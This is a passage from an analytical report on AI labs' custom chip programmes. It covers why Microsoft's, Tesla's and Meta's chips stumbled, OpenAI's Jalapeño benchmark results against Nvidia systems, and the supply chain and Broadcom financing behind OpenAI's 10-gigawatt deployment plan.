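| Changed requirements | Maia 100's design predated the boom in language models | Unnamed sources |
| | OpenAI asked for new features late in Braga's development | Unnamed sources |
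| Staff departures | Some Braga teams lost up to 20% of their members | Unnamed sources |
| | About 20 engineers left Dojo shortly before it closed | Unnamed sources |
| Better or more plentiful merchant chips | Tesla could get the GPUs whose scarcity had helped to justify Dojo | Musk gave the original reason; the link to the closure is an inference |
| Weak software | Meta hadn't optimised its first chip for its most complex models | Meta's engineers |
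| Strategy | Tesla chose one chip family over two | Musk |
| | Microsoft scrapped its training chip | Unnamed sources, who gave no reason |

The causes also affected one another. At Microsoft, late changes made the design unstable, managers held to the deadline, and people left under the strain. Their departures look more like a result of the project's trouble than its cause, though they would have slowed the work further. At Tesla the order is harder to establish. Engineers may have left because Dojo was losing support, or Musk may have closed it partly because so many had left. Musk publicly cited only the duplicated design work, but a chief executive has good reason to prefer that explanation.

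Nvidia's progress made every delay more expensive, as in the earlier break-even example. Changed requirements first set a chip project back, and the project then falls further behind because merchant chips improve while the engineers fix the problem.

The detail most relevant to an AI lab is that OpenAI's requests for new features helped delay Braga. A lab's researchers know its models well, but they also keep finding new things they want the chip to do. Microsoft's managers could have refused requests from another company, but a lab's managers will find it harder to refuse colleagues who build its main product. A short design schedule, like the nine months OpenAI reported for Jalapeño, helps because it leaves less time for new requests.

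### Were these failures?

Meta's and Microsoft's records fit the pattern that Novak and Stern found in luxury cars, where in-house systems started behind outsourced ones but improved more over time. Meta abandoned its first chip, but its second did its assigned work at a lower cost than GPUs. Microsoft barely used its first Maia chip, put the second into Copilot and plans to make the third its main inference system. Calling Maia a failure in mid-2025, as a reviewer probably would have, now looks premature.

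This is weaker evidence for persistence than it seems. Companies keep funding programmes that show some promise, so those that reach a third generation were probably better from the start. Microsoft's third chip hasn't served a customer yet. Meta took about four years to get from its first design to a chip it could use widely, and Microsoft took about seven. Both could fund the wait with profits from other businesses.

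Cancelling a chip that can't break even can also be the right decision. Meta cancelled its first chip after a small trial revealed its weaknesses, so it lost the cost of the design but avoided deploying a poor chip across its data centres. Tesla took longer to cancel Dojo, and kept investing in it for two years after Musk said that a better supply of GPUs might make it unnecessary.

There is no sign in these cases that a cancelled chip paid for itself by lowering Nvidia's prices. Nvidia's margins stayed high, and Meta placed its large GPU orders after it had dropped its first chip, when it had the least bargaining power. Dojo was too small to worry Nvidia.

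It is more plausible that staff gained useful experience. Meta's engineers learned from the first MTIA what the second one needed. Tesla moved the remaining Dojo engineers to its other computing projects, where their experience may have helped AI5. But Tesla also lost Bannon and the group that went to DensityAI, which gained some of the training Tesla had paid for.

Meta's solution to its early trouble is the easiest for a lab to copy. It used its second chip for the work that suited it, ranking feeds and advertising, and left the rest to GPUs. A lab could start with its smaller models, which answer simple requests in enormous volume and place much lower demands on a chip's memory and network than its largest model does. This would reduce the possible savings but make the first chip more likely to do useful work.

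## Measured results from OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

OpenAI published test results for Jalapeño in August 2026, before any customer had used the chip. It compared Jalapeño with two named Nvidia systems and gave figures for all three, whereas Microsoft left Nvidia out of the comparisons in its Maia 200 launch. No other independent AI lab has published measurements of its own chip. The results are very good for a first attempt, but Jalapeño's lead is in work per watt and not always in work per chip. OpenAI also didn't compare it with Nvidia's newest system.

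### A chip designed around memory

An accelerator answers a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, which takes mostly arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. Memory usually limits this second stage, because the chip has to fetch both the weights and the results it has saved from earlier in the conversation (the KV cache). OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes a design meant to cut the time spent waiting for memory by moving data as little as possible.

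OpenAI's engineers divided the processor into 64 core slices and paired each with its own slice of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Each core slice works mainly on data in its own memory slice. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes two networks that connect the slices. One is fast and handles the few patterns of data exchange that language models use constantly, and the other is more flexible and carries all other traffic.

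This arrangement makes the software harder to write. Programmers have to place each piece of data in the right slice, and the chip has to fetch it just before the cores need it. In the SemiAnalysis article *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) point out that other accelerators let programmers schedule these fetches, which is more predictable. They think OpenAI handles the problem by having Codex, its AI programming agent, search for code that fetches data on time.

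The table compares Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB300, the main system in OpenAI's tests, and with Rubin, the GB300's successor. The Rubin figures draw on Shan and colleagues and on *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). Nvidia's figures are per GPU.

| | Jalapeño | GB300 | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,400 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
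| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 15.4 | 8 | about 22 |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic, thousand trillion operations per second | 13.4 | 15 | 35 |
| Memory speed per kilowatt | 22 | 6 | 10–12 |
| Arithmetic per kilowatt | 19 | 11 | 15–19 |

Jalapeño's arithmetic is about as fast per watt as Rubin's at Rubin's lower power setting, but its memory is about twice as fast per watt. Its advantage should therefore be largest when memory speed limits performance, as it does when a system generates answers quickly for a few users at a time. Tom's Hardware doubts that the chip's fastest number format is precise enough for training.

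OpenAI writes the software for its chip design. Broadcom implements the chip and supplies the network switches, and Celestica helped to design the boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometre process. One rack holds 128 chips, and a second rack beside it holds the ordinary processors that feed them data. Shan and colleagues estimate that the pair draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per Jalapeño. Sixteen of the chip racks can work together as one system of 2,048 chips.

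OpenAI's large racks have enough memory for mixture-of-experts models, which could cause trouble for a small, isolated chip. The 128 chips in a rack have more than 27 terabytes in total, and a model with a trillion weights takes up only about half a terabyte at 4 bits per weight. That leaves plenty of room for users' conversations or a much larger model.

OpenAI also chose to use the same chips for reading prompts and writing answers. This surprised Shan and colleagues, because Nvidia's and AMD's systems often run faster when operators assign separate groups of GPUs to the two stages. OpenAI's reason is that the balance of work between the stages varies with the time of day and the type of product. With separate groups, a rush of long prompts would leave the answer-writing chips idle while requests queued. Separate groups can still be more efficient when demand is large and steady.

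### The August tests

InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark for serving AI models, measures how many tokens a system processes and how quickly each user gets an answer. Operators have to trade one for the other, because handling more requests together keeps the chips busier but makes each user wait longer.

OpenAI tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download: its own GPT-OSS, with about 120 billion weights; DeepSeek R1, with about 670 billion; and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with about a trillion. Each request had roughly 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, like a question about a long document. Each pair in the table lists Jalapeño's figure first and Nvidia's second. Throughput counts input and output tokens together.

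| Measure | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | 85,448 / 44,960 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 18,195 / 11,862 |
| Jalapeño's lead | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Shortest time to a complete answer, seconds | 1.03 / 1.80 | 1.65 / 5.99 | 1.56 / 5.31 |
| Jalapeño's lead | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 3.4 times |
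| Fastest output for one user, tokens per second | 1,459 / 535 | 700 / 169 | 694 / 182 |

OpenAI's two headline results are that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt and answered 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. Jalapeño reached its peak work per watt while serving many users at once. Its shortest answer times appear to come from runs with very few users, because at the top speed of 700 tokens a second, writing 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 seconds of the 1.65-second answer time. OpenAI can choose either gain or some of each, but it can't get both in full from one chip at the same time.

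Jalapeño did up to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the older GB200 and 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as the GB300. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* notes that OpenAI published no GB300 figure for GPT-OSS.

OpenAI's appendix also contains some very large ratios, which deserve less attention. For example, Jalapeño did 104 times as much work per watt as the GB300 when both gave each DeepSeek R1 user 169 tokens a second. But that was the GB300's top speed, at which it served very few users. Jalapeño's work as a share of its own peak is a more useful measure. It was 62% at that speed, and at the Nvidia systems' top speeds it was 37% on Kimi K2.5 and 27% on GPT-OSS.

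These tests ran both chips without speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Nvidia's customers already use it. When OpenAI let the GB300 use it on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead in work per watt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times, and its lead in answer time fell from 3.6 to 2.2 times, according to ServeTheHome. OpenAI expects the technique to cut Jalapeño's response times to between a third and a fifth of their current length without using more energy, but has not yet published a test.

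### Work per watt and work per chip

OpenAI reported throughput per kilowatt of rated power, so multiplying by a chip's rated power gives the throughput per chip. On DeepSeek R1, a Jalapeño, rated at 0.7 kW, processed about 13,700 tokens a second (19,641 × 0.7), and a GB300, rated at 1.4 kW, processed about 16,500 (11,781 × 1.4).

| Model | Tokens per second per Jalapeño | Tokens per second per Nvidia GPU | Jalapeño as a share of Nvidia |
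| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS | 59,800 | 54,000 (GB200) | 111% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,700 | 16,500 (GB300) | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12,700 | 16,600 (GB300) | 77% |

Whether performance per watt or per chip matters more depends on what the lab is short of. With 100 megawatts for its accelerators, a lab could run about 143,000 Jalapeños or 71,000 GB300s, and the Jalapeños would process 1.7 times as many DeepSeek R1 tokens. If the lab had power to spare but could get only 50,000 chips of either kind, it would process 20% more tokens with the GB300s. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is currently short of power, not money or floor space, so it has good reason to judge its chip by tokens per watt.

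TechRadar accuses OpenAI of cherry-picking by reporting results per kilowatt. The complaint is partly fair, because one Nvidia GB300 does more work than one Jalapeño. But a GB300 also contains more hardware, with two large processor dies (pieces of silicon) to Jalapeño's one. Jalapeño did about 1.7 times as much work per die on DeepSeek R1, and about 11% more per gigabyte of memory. If foundry capacity were the limit, Jalapeño would therefore look better than the per-chip figures suggest, although its newer manufacturing process and memory probably cost more.

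Using rated power adds some uncertainty. Jalapeño drew no more than 550 watts in the tests, and using that figure would make its lead larger. But OpenAI gives no measured figure for Nvidia's GPUs, which may also have drawn less than their rating. Shan and colleagues count all the power a site draws from the grid, including power for processors, switches and cooling, and still find that Jalapeño did nearly twice as much work per megawatt as the GB200 did in its best result on GPT-OSS.

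### How far outsiders have checked the results

SemiAnalysis staff watched the benchmark run at OpenAI's laboratory, but they did not repeat the tests independently, and OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They confirmed that the models scored about the same on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, whether they ran on Jalapeño or on Nvidia's chips. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI gained speed by making the chip's calculations too imprecise, although the problems are easy enough that a small loss of quality might not show.

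A more serious gap is that nobody has published Jalapeño results for agents, which OpenAI names as a main reason for the design. An agent works through a task in many steps, and the text it must track grows with each one. The serving system has to store that text's KV cache and send each new step to the chips that hold it. InferenceX's single questions don't test this. SemiAnalysis's newer benchmark, AgentX, replays recorded coding sessions. SemiAnalysis warns that systems that do well on single questions may do worse on it.

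NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Rubin processed up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 on AgentX. The 30-fold figure probably applies at a speed where the GB300 performs poorly, as with OpenAI's 104-fold figure. OpenAI has published no result to compare with Nvidia's.

The three models were also no longer the leading open-weight models by August. Nvidia and AMD had published results for newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Larger and newer models are usually harder to get running on a new chip. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's lead was larger in internal tests on OpenAI's own frontier models, but it gave no figures.

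Analysts disagree about how mature the software is. Shan and colleagues consider it proven and expect most remaining problems to be in hardware, such as producing enough chips and keeping them running. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls the software's maturity a weak point. TechInsights' caution seems more justified for now, because by SemiAnalysis's own account the tests left out much of what serving software has to do for real users.

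The tests give some reassurance about the chip's flexibility. OpenAI hadn't planned to run any of the three models when it designed Jalapeño, yet its team got them working well within two months. But all three are mixture-of-experts models, which were already common when OpenAI's engineers were working out the chip's architecture. The results show that Jalapeño isn't tied to OpenAI's own models, but not how it would handle a new kind of model.

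### Jalapeño against Nvidia's Rubin

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with the GB300 somewhat unfair because Jalapeño really competes with Rubin. Both chips use HBM4, and Nvidia taped out Rubin in October 2025, only a month before OpenAI taped out Jalapeño. By August, Nvidia had started shipping Rubin to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

SemiAnalysis therefore compared Jalapeño's DeepSeek R1 results with Rubin results that the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though Rubin used speculative decoding and Jalapeño didn't. The two produced almost the same output per dollar of equipment and operating costs. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's result per dollar to Broadcom's margins, which are high but lower than Nvidia's.

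The Rubin figures are no more independent than OpenAI's. CoreWeave measured them on a pre-production rack, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified them. The software for both chips was also at an early stage.

Jalapeño may not beat Rubin in every setting, judging by other published ratios. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Rubin produces nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds of up to 100 tokens a second per user. At its peak, Jalapeño did 1.5 times the work of a GB300 that used speculative decoding. These figures would put Rubin about a third ahead when serving many users slowly. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counted input tokens and rated chip power, while SemiAnalysis counted output tokens and all the power. At 200 tokens a second, Rubin produces about four times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300, so it is also strong at the higher speeds where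 Jalapeño did best against the GB300.

Rubin's price is also the one to use in the break-even calculation, because OpenAI would otherwise be buying Rubin GPUs when Jalapeño reaches volume production. On paper, one Jalapeño has 38% of a Rubin GPU's arithmetic speed and 69% of its memory speed. If r were 0.5, a Jalapeño would have to cost less than half as much as a Rubin GPU to save money.

If Jalapeño only matched Rubin per dollar, OpenAI would have no savings to recover the cost of designing it, unless a power shortage made Jalapeño's efficiency worth more than the price comparison suggests. Shan and colleagues expect speculative decoding to cut Jalapeño's cost per token by a factor of three to five, which would put it well ahead of Rubin's July results. However, Rubin already benefits from this technique and will also improve.

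### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI reports that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues report about 16 months from hiring the first team members. Both figures can be right because they have different starting points. According to ServeTheHome's account of OpenAI's conference talk, the nine months began with the first version of the chip's logic.

| Date | Step |
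| --- | --- |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team and starts design work |
| Late 2024 | The team has an architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | Engineers begin writing the logic (counting back nine months from tape-out) |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | First samples run in the laboratory |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results |
| 2027, mostly towards the end | Volume production |

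The seven months before logic design began were in the normal range for measuring a workload and choosing an architecture. The nine-month period that followed was unusually short. SiMa.ai, for example, took 18 months from first logic to tape-out for its second chip. OpenAI's June announcement described the nine months as running from design to production, which is misleading because the chip had not entered volume production.

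The bulk of production will come more than three years after the first hires. The architecture will be about three years old by then, so OpenAI still faces the risk that models will change before the chip is widely used, even though the design phase was quick.

OpenAI ran its tests on A0, the first version of the silicon. A revised version, B0, was already at the factory in August, and Shan and colleagues report that it does roughly 25% more work per watt. They describe the changes as optimisations and mention no serious fault. If OpenAI ships B0, Jalapeño, like most chips, will not meet the definition of first-silicon success in Siemens' survey, even though its first samples worked well.

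### What OpenAI credits to AI

OpenAI says its models helped engineers explore designs, shortened the cycle of testing and correction, and improved the arithmetic circuits. It says AI made the matrix-multiplication units 10% smaller, which left room for more of them. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI didn't specify the conditions under which it measured such gains, so outsiders can't compare them with other companies' circuits.

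OpenAI also told the conference that it was still making major changes on the day it froze the chip's logic. Late changes had made Microsoft's Braga chip unstable. AI could reduce that risk if it lets a team test changes much faster, and this benefit may be more valuable to a lab than a smaller circuit.

The evidence that AI helped with software is stronger, because outsiders saw some of the results. OpenAI's team used Codex to write and tune the kernels for the three test models. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts, though OpenAI notes that the whole model didn't speed up by that much. In successive results the team sent to SemiAnalysis, throughput more than doubled at some speeds in less than two weeks. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5%, so engineers and Codex can test code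 without waiting for hardware.

Software is the largest item in IBS's estimate of chip design costs. If AI can write good kernels this quickly, a lab could spend less on each generation and get closer to the chip's peak speed sooner. The years of work that Nvidia and its customers have put into CUDA would also protect Nvidia less.

Nobody can tell how long Jalapeño would have taken without AI. OpenAI had experienced engineers and Broadcom's circuits. Google built its first TPU in 15 months without today's AI, though that chip was far simpler. OpenAI also sells Codex and plans to offer business customers the more powerful version it used internally, so it benefits from giving AI more of the credit.

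### Deployment by December 2026, and the next two generations

OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño in its own computing infrastructure by the end of 2026. As of December 5, there was no public report that it had. The company had run Codex and ChatGPT on the chip in the laboratory, which is not production use. In August it was still qualifying the chip, and Shan and colleagues reported that OpenAI would collect reliability data with data-centre partners through January 2027. Any systems installed before then are likely to be few and partly experimental.

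SemiAnalysis says OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 80,000 Jalapeños, close to the 83,000 needed to break even in the earlier example with r = 0.8.

The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported at the start of December that OpenAI is discussing a larger installation, of about 300 megawatts, in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. That would be about 240,000 chips, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, places the site near Austin, Texas, and adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) relays that OpenAI is discussing other projects too, and that large shipments won't start until the end of 2027. That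 date agrees with SemiAnalysis's production schedule.

Even when the chips arrive, OpenAI may not move all its inference to them. TechInsights expects it to run new or heavily used models on Jalapeño and leave many older ones on their current hardware, because business customers build products around a particular model and expect it to keep working.

OpenAI said in August that a second generation was deep in development and a third was taking shape. ServeTheHome reports that the second aims for better performance per watt and the third for fast responses at a reasonable cost. OpenAI has not published specifications or dates for either. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that the company expects to be busy with Jalapeño for a long time, though it now says a wider rollout is possible.

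The timing of OpenAI's second-generation chip will affect how many Jalapeños the company builds. Nvidia will probably have a successor to Rubin on sale or close to it by the end of 2027, when most of the first Jalapeños are due. If OpenAI's second chip is ready soon afterwards, the company would do better to order that instead of more Jalapeños, and would spread the cost of the first design over fewer chips. If the second chip is late, OpenAI will have to either order more of an ageing chip or go back to Nvidia for the extra capacity.

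## Capital and supply: what the contracts and financing show

The Jalapeño chip works in the laboratory, but OpenAI needs about a million of them in 2027 and several million in 2028 to run ChatGPT on it. The factories that make the chips also supply Nvidia, and OpenAI can't pay for the chips out of its own income.

### One chip and its suppliers

TSMC makes the Jalapeño chip, and Broadcom, the design partner, arranges the production. Samsung and Intel also run advanced production lines, but their manufacturing rules differ, so moving the chip to either would mean repeating much of the layout work. At the end of 2025, Broadcom saw no clear bottleneck in TSMC's most advanced processes, according to the call summary in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Nine months later, its chief executive, Hock Tan, based his sales forecast on supplies of leading-edge wafers, substrates and HBM, according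 to the transcript in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

The HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so the companies can't increase output quickly without making less of their other memory. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said that the growing amount of memory in custom chips is lowering the company's gross margin.

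TSMC does most of the world's advanced packaging, and a few specialist companies make the substrates, the layered boards that carry power and signals to the processor and memory. Broadcom is opening its own substrate plant in Singapore in its 2027 financial year, which began in November 2026. Tan expects the plant to relieve a key part of the shortage.

Celestica then builds the finished parts into racks. Several other contract manufacturers could do this work, so Celestica is probably the easiest supplier to replace. Finally, the racks need a building with power and cooling. Tan told investors that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips, but that he worries whether customers can install them in time.

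The table's booking times for racks, buildings and electricity are rules of thumb. The others come from Broadcom, which had secured supply through 2028 by March 2026, according to the call summary on VectorShift.

| Stage | Who controls supply | Late 2026 | How far ahead to book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers | TSMC | Tight | Two to three years |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Tight, with rising costs | Two to three years |
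| Packaging and substrates | TSMC and a few substrate makers | Tight | Two to three years |
| Design partner | Broadcom | Customers want more than it can ship | Two to three years |
| Racks | Celestica and similar companies | Little sign of shortage | Months |
| Data centre | Cloud companies and developers | Some sites may be late | One to three years |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Scarce in many places | Often several years |

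A lab that started a chip programme today would therefore compete for capacity in 2029. OpenAI is better placed because Broadcom booked capacity early. But Broadcom also supplies Google, Anthropic and Meta, and in a shortage it can decide who gets chips first. Tan expects Anthropic to be the largest buyer of its custom accelerators in 2027 and 2028, with OpenAI second in 2028.

### What a gigawatt contains

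At SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.25 kilowatts per Jalapeño, a gigawatt would power 800,000 chips. With 216 gigabytes each, they would hold about 173 petabytes of HBM (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). If cooling and other losses in the building added another 20%, a gigawatt would power about 670,000 chips with 144 petabytes of HBM.

The silicon for those 800,000 processors is a surprisingly small order. A standard wafer has room for about 60 of the largest dies a factory can print. If 40 of them worked, OpenAI would need 20,000 wafers, less than a week of TSMC's 3-nanometre output by most industry estimates.

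The memory is a much larger order. In 2025 the research firm TrendForce forecast that HBM makers would ship more than 30 billion gigabits in 2026, or about 3,750 petabytes. One gigawatt of Jalapeños would use nearly 5% of that and ten would use almost half, although OpenAI would spread the purchases over several years while the memory makers expanded. OpenAI also has less room to cut back on memory than on any other part, because Jalapeño's main advantage is how fast it can read its memory.

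### The 10-gigawatt agreement

Under the October 2025 agreement, Broadcom would begin installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish installing all 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, according to OpenAI (2025). RTÉ reported that 10 gigawatts would meet the power needs of more than 8 million American households.

The announcement was less firm than it sounded. OpenAI and Broadcom already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, but for the racks they had signed only a term sheet, which usually leaves the main commitments to a later contract. They didn't publish a price. Fortune (2025) cited people familiar with the matter who expected OpenAI to spend tens of billions of dollars on Broadcom's chips. The Information later reported that the companies hadn't worked out how OpenAI would pay.

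Broadcom has since told investors that it expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027 and more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028. On that schedule, OpenAI would need to add at most 3.7 gigawatts in 2029 to reach 10.

The 2027 figure looks ambitious, since SemiAnalysis expects OpenAI to get most of its Jalapeños towards the end of that year. Tan also allows for some delay. His customers plan a total of about 30 gigawatts for the 2027 and 2028 financial years, but he told investors that Broadcom's forecast of $345 billion in AI chip sales over those two years assumes somewhat less will be ready.

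The first phase would cost about $18 billion, and all 10 gigawatts up to $180 billion for chip production alone, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. The first phase covers 1.3 gigawatts, or about a million Jalapeños, so each chip would cost roughly $17,000. This is the best available estimate of C, the lab's cost per chip in the break-even formula, and it falls between the $15,000 and $20,000 in the earlier table. The estimate is rough because the $18 billion may include racks and network switches. The full project would cost up to $18 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $14 billion for the first phase, so OpenAI may expect later chips to cost more per gigawatt.

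Tan claims custom chips do the same work as GPUs at less than half the cost. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, had calculated that Broadcom earns $11–12 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $40 billion suggested by a competitor. Rasgon's figure is probably too low, because it divides Broadcom's sales by all 30 gigawatts, including those Tan expects to slip. Tan's claim is also hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's finding that Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin produce about the same output per dollar. Both could be right if much of the cost comes from things Broadcom doesn't sell, such as buildings, electricity and ordinary processors. SemiAnalysis may also have assumed a higher price for Jalapeño than OpenAI will pay.

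### How Broadcom finances its customers

Tan told investors that four of Broadcom's six custom-chip customers can pay for their own chips, but that OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet. He compared the two to "two geniuses in the middle of outer Mongolia" who need help to get to college.

The help comes through a financing platform that Broadcom set up in June 2026 with two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone. Apollo (2026) describes a plan to support more than 20 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. The investors pay for the equipment, the lab uses it, and the lab's payments over the following years repay the investors. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) quotes Thuener explaining that this bridges the gap between the labs' cash flow and the up-front investment they need to make.

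| Date (2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May | Apollo and Blackstone are in talks to lend about $35 billion |
| June | The platform completes the $35 billion deal, for more than a gigawatt of chips for Anthropic |
| August | Broadcom is in talks to raise another $60–70 billion |
| October | Broadcom is arranging about $60 billion for Anthropic and other companies |

Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) called the first deal one of the largest ever in private credit (loans from investment firms instead of banks or the bond market). The August talks could bring the total to up to $100 billion, according to The Standard's *Broadcom in talks to raise more than US60 bln in debt*. The October figure comes from The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (2026). OpenAI may be among the "other companies",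 but neither it nor Broadcom has announced a completed financing for Jalapeño.

The first deal paid for about a twentieth of the platform's 20-gigawatt target, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the whole target would cost $700 billion. The $35 billion is well above what Broadcom earns per gigawatt, presumably because the deal also covers equipment and services from other companies.

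### Who loses if a lab can't pay

In the Anthropic deal, Broadcom would bear much of the loss if the lab's payments and the value of the equipment fell short, because it promised to cover part of the investors' losses. According to The Next Web, this backstop allowed the senior debt, which is repaid first, to get an investment-grade rating and therefore a lower interest rate. Thuener described such guarantees as modest and low-risk. On the same call, he confirmed an analyst's statement that Broadcom's filing put its maximum exposure on the first deal at about $29 billion, which is 83% of the $35 billion.

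Broadcom would lose the full $29 billion only if Anthropic stopped paying early and the chips turned out to be nearly worthless. That loss would equal about two quarters of Broadcom's free cash flow, which was $13.7 billion in the quarter it reported in September. But the same guarantee on each of the 20 gigawatts would total $580 billion. When the analyst asked whether later deals would look similar, Thuener said only that Broadcom would judge each one separately.

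Jalapeño is riskier collateral for lenders than the chips in Anthropic's deal. Those are Google's TPUs, which Google and more than 100 of its cloud customers already use. If Anthropic stopped paying, the owners could look for another tenant who knows how to run them. OpenAI is the only user Jalapeño has had, and it writes the chip's software. This is an example of Williamson's asset specificity, since the features that tailor a chip to one lab also make it poor collateral. Jalapeño runs other developers' open models, so it would have some value to a new owner, but that owner would need OpenAI's software or a year or more to write its own.

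Borrowing also makes each chip more expensive. If OpenAI paid for a $17,000 chip in five equal annual instalments, it would pay about $21,300 in all at 8% interest, and about $19,100 at 4%, the average rate on Broadcom's fixed-rate debt. Over a million chips the difference is more than $2 billion, several times the reported cost of designing an AI chip. A hyperscaler that pays from its profits or borrows cheaply therefore has a lower break-even point than a lab with an identical chip.

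### Microsoft's part

In May 2026 The Information reported that an OpenAI executive had told colleagues in an April memo that Broadcom would finance the first phase only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of the chips. Microsoft would install them in its data centres and rent them back to OpenAI, according to Newsquawk's summary of the report, *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*. Forty per cent of the first phase is about $7 billion. A commitment from Microsoft could make Broadcom more confident of getting its money back.

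Sachin Katti, who manages OpenAI's computing infrastructure, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" in an internal message, although the condition would apply only to the first chip. One likely reason is that Microsoft would expect a profit on the rent, which would use up part of what OpenAI saved by avoiding Nvidia's margin.

Microsoft hadn't agreed by May, and it hasn't announced a commitment since. According to the memo, the financing terms would change if Microsoft refused. Broadcom thought it was OpenAI's job to make sure that Microsoft bought the chips, according to Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops*. By September, Tan was telling investors that the 1.3-gigawatt deployment was on track and that OpenAI would be able to use the Apollo and Blackstone platform. The companies may have found another way to pay, or they may still be negotiating. OpenAI has reportedly discussed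 leasing a 300-megawatt site from SB Energy, which could house nearly a quarter of the first phase outside Microsoft's facilities.

An October 2025 agreement gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's chip designs but excludes consumer devices. If Maia turns out better than Jalapeño, Microsoft has little reason to buy Jalapeños except to keep a large customer.

### The sums beside OpenAI's income

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it was earning $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. At that rate, the first phase of Jalapeño would take nine months of revenue, and the full project seven and a half years. OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly and will probably be much higher by 2029, but so far its costs have grown with it. It has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly twice its annual revenue at the March rate. Stocktwits reports that OpenAI expects to use up more than $200 billion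 through 2029, a total that probably includes the chip project.

Tan defends the lending by arguing that each gigawatt a lab installs could bring in $30 billion of revenue a year. OpenAI's own figures make this less far-fetched than it sounds. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so its March revenue came to about $13 billion per gigawatt. But roughly half of that capacity did research, which earns nothing directly, and the inference half brought in about $25 billion per gigawatt. (OpenAI had probably added capacity by March, which would lower both figures.)

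If each new gigawatt earned $25 billion a year, it would earn back the $14 billion cost of its Jalapeños within seven months, before other costs. The difficulty is finding enough customers, because ten gigawatts of inference at that rate would require $250 billion of new revenue a year, about ten times OpenAI's annual rate in March. The price of a token has also tended to fall quickly, so OpenAI would have to sell far more tokens per gigawatt to keep its revenue steady.

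For now OpenAI depends on investors, who committed $122 billion in the funding round it closed in March. Nvidia contributed $30 billion of that, so some of the money behind Jalapeño comes from the company whose chips it is meant to replace. Lenders have been more cautious. The Decoder reported that SoftBank had to cut a planned loan backed by its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders couldn't reliably value a private company. A lab's chip programme could therefore fail for lack of credit even if its chip is good.

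### How much independence a custom chip brings

Tan has argued that a company that makes its own chips controls its destiny. His company, Broadcom, sells the service of helping others do this, so the claim needs checking against what OpenAI would stop buying from others.

| What OpenAI needs | With Nvidia's GPUs | With Jalapeño |
| --- | --- | --- |
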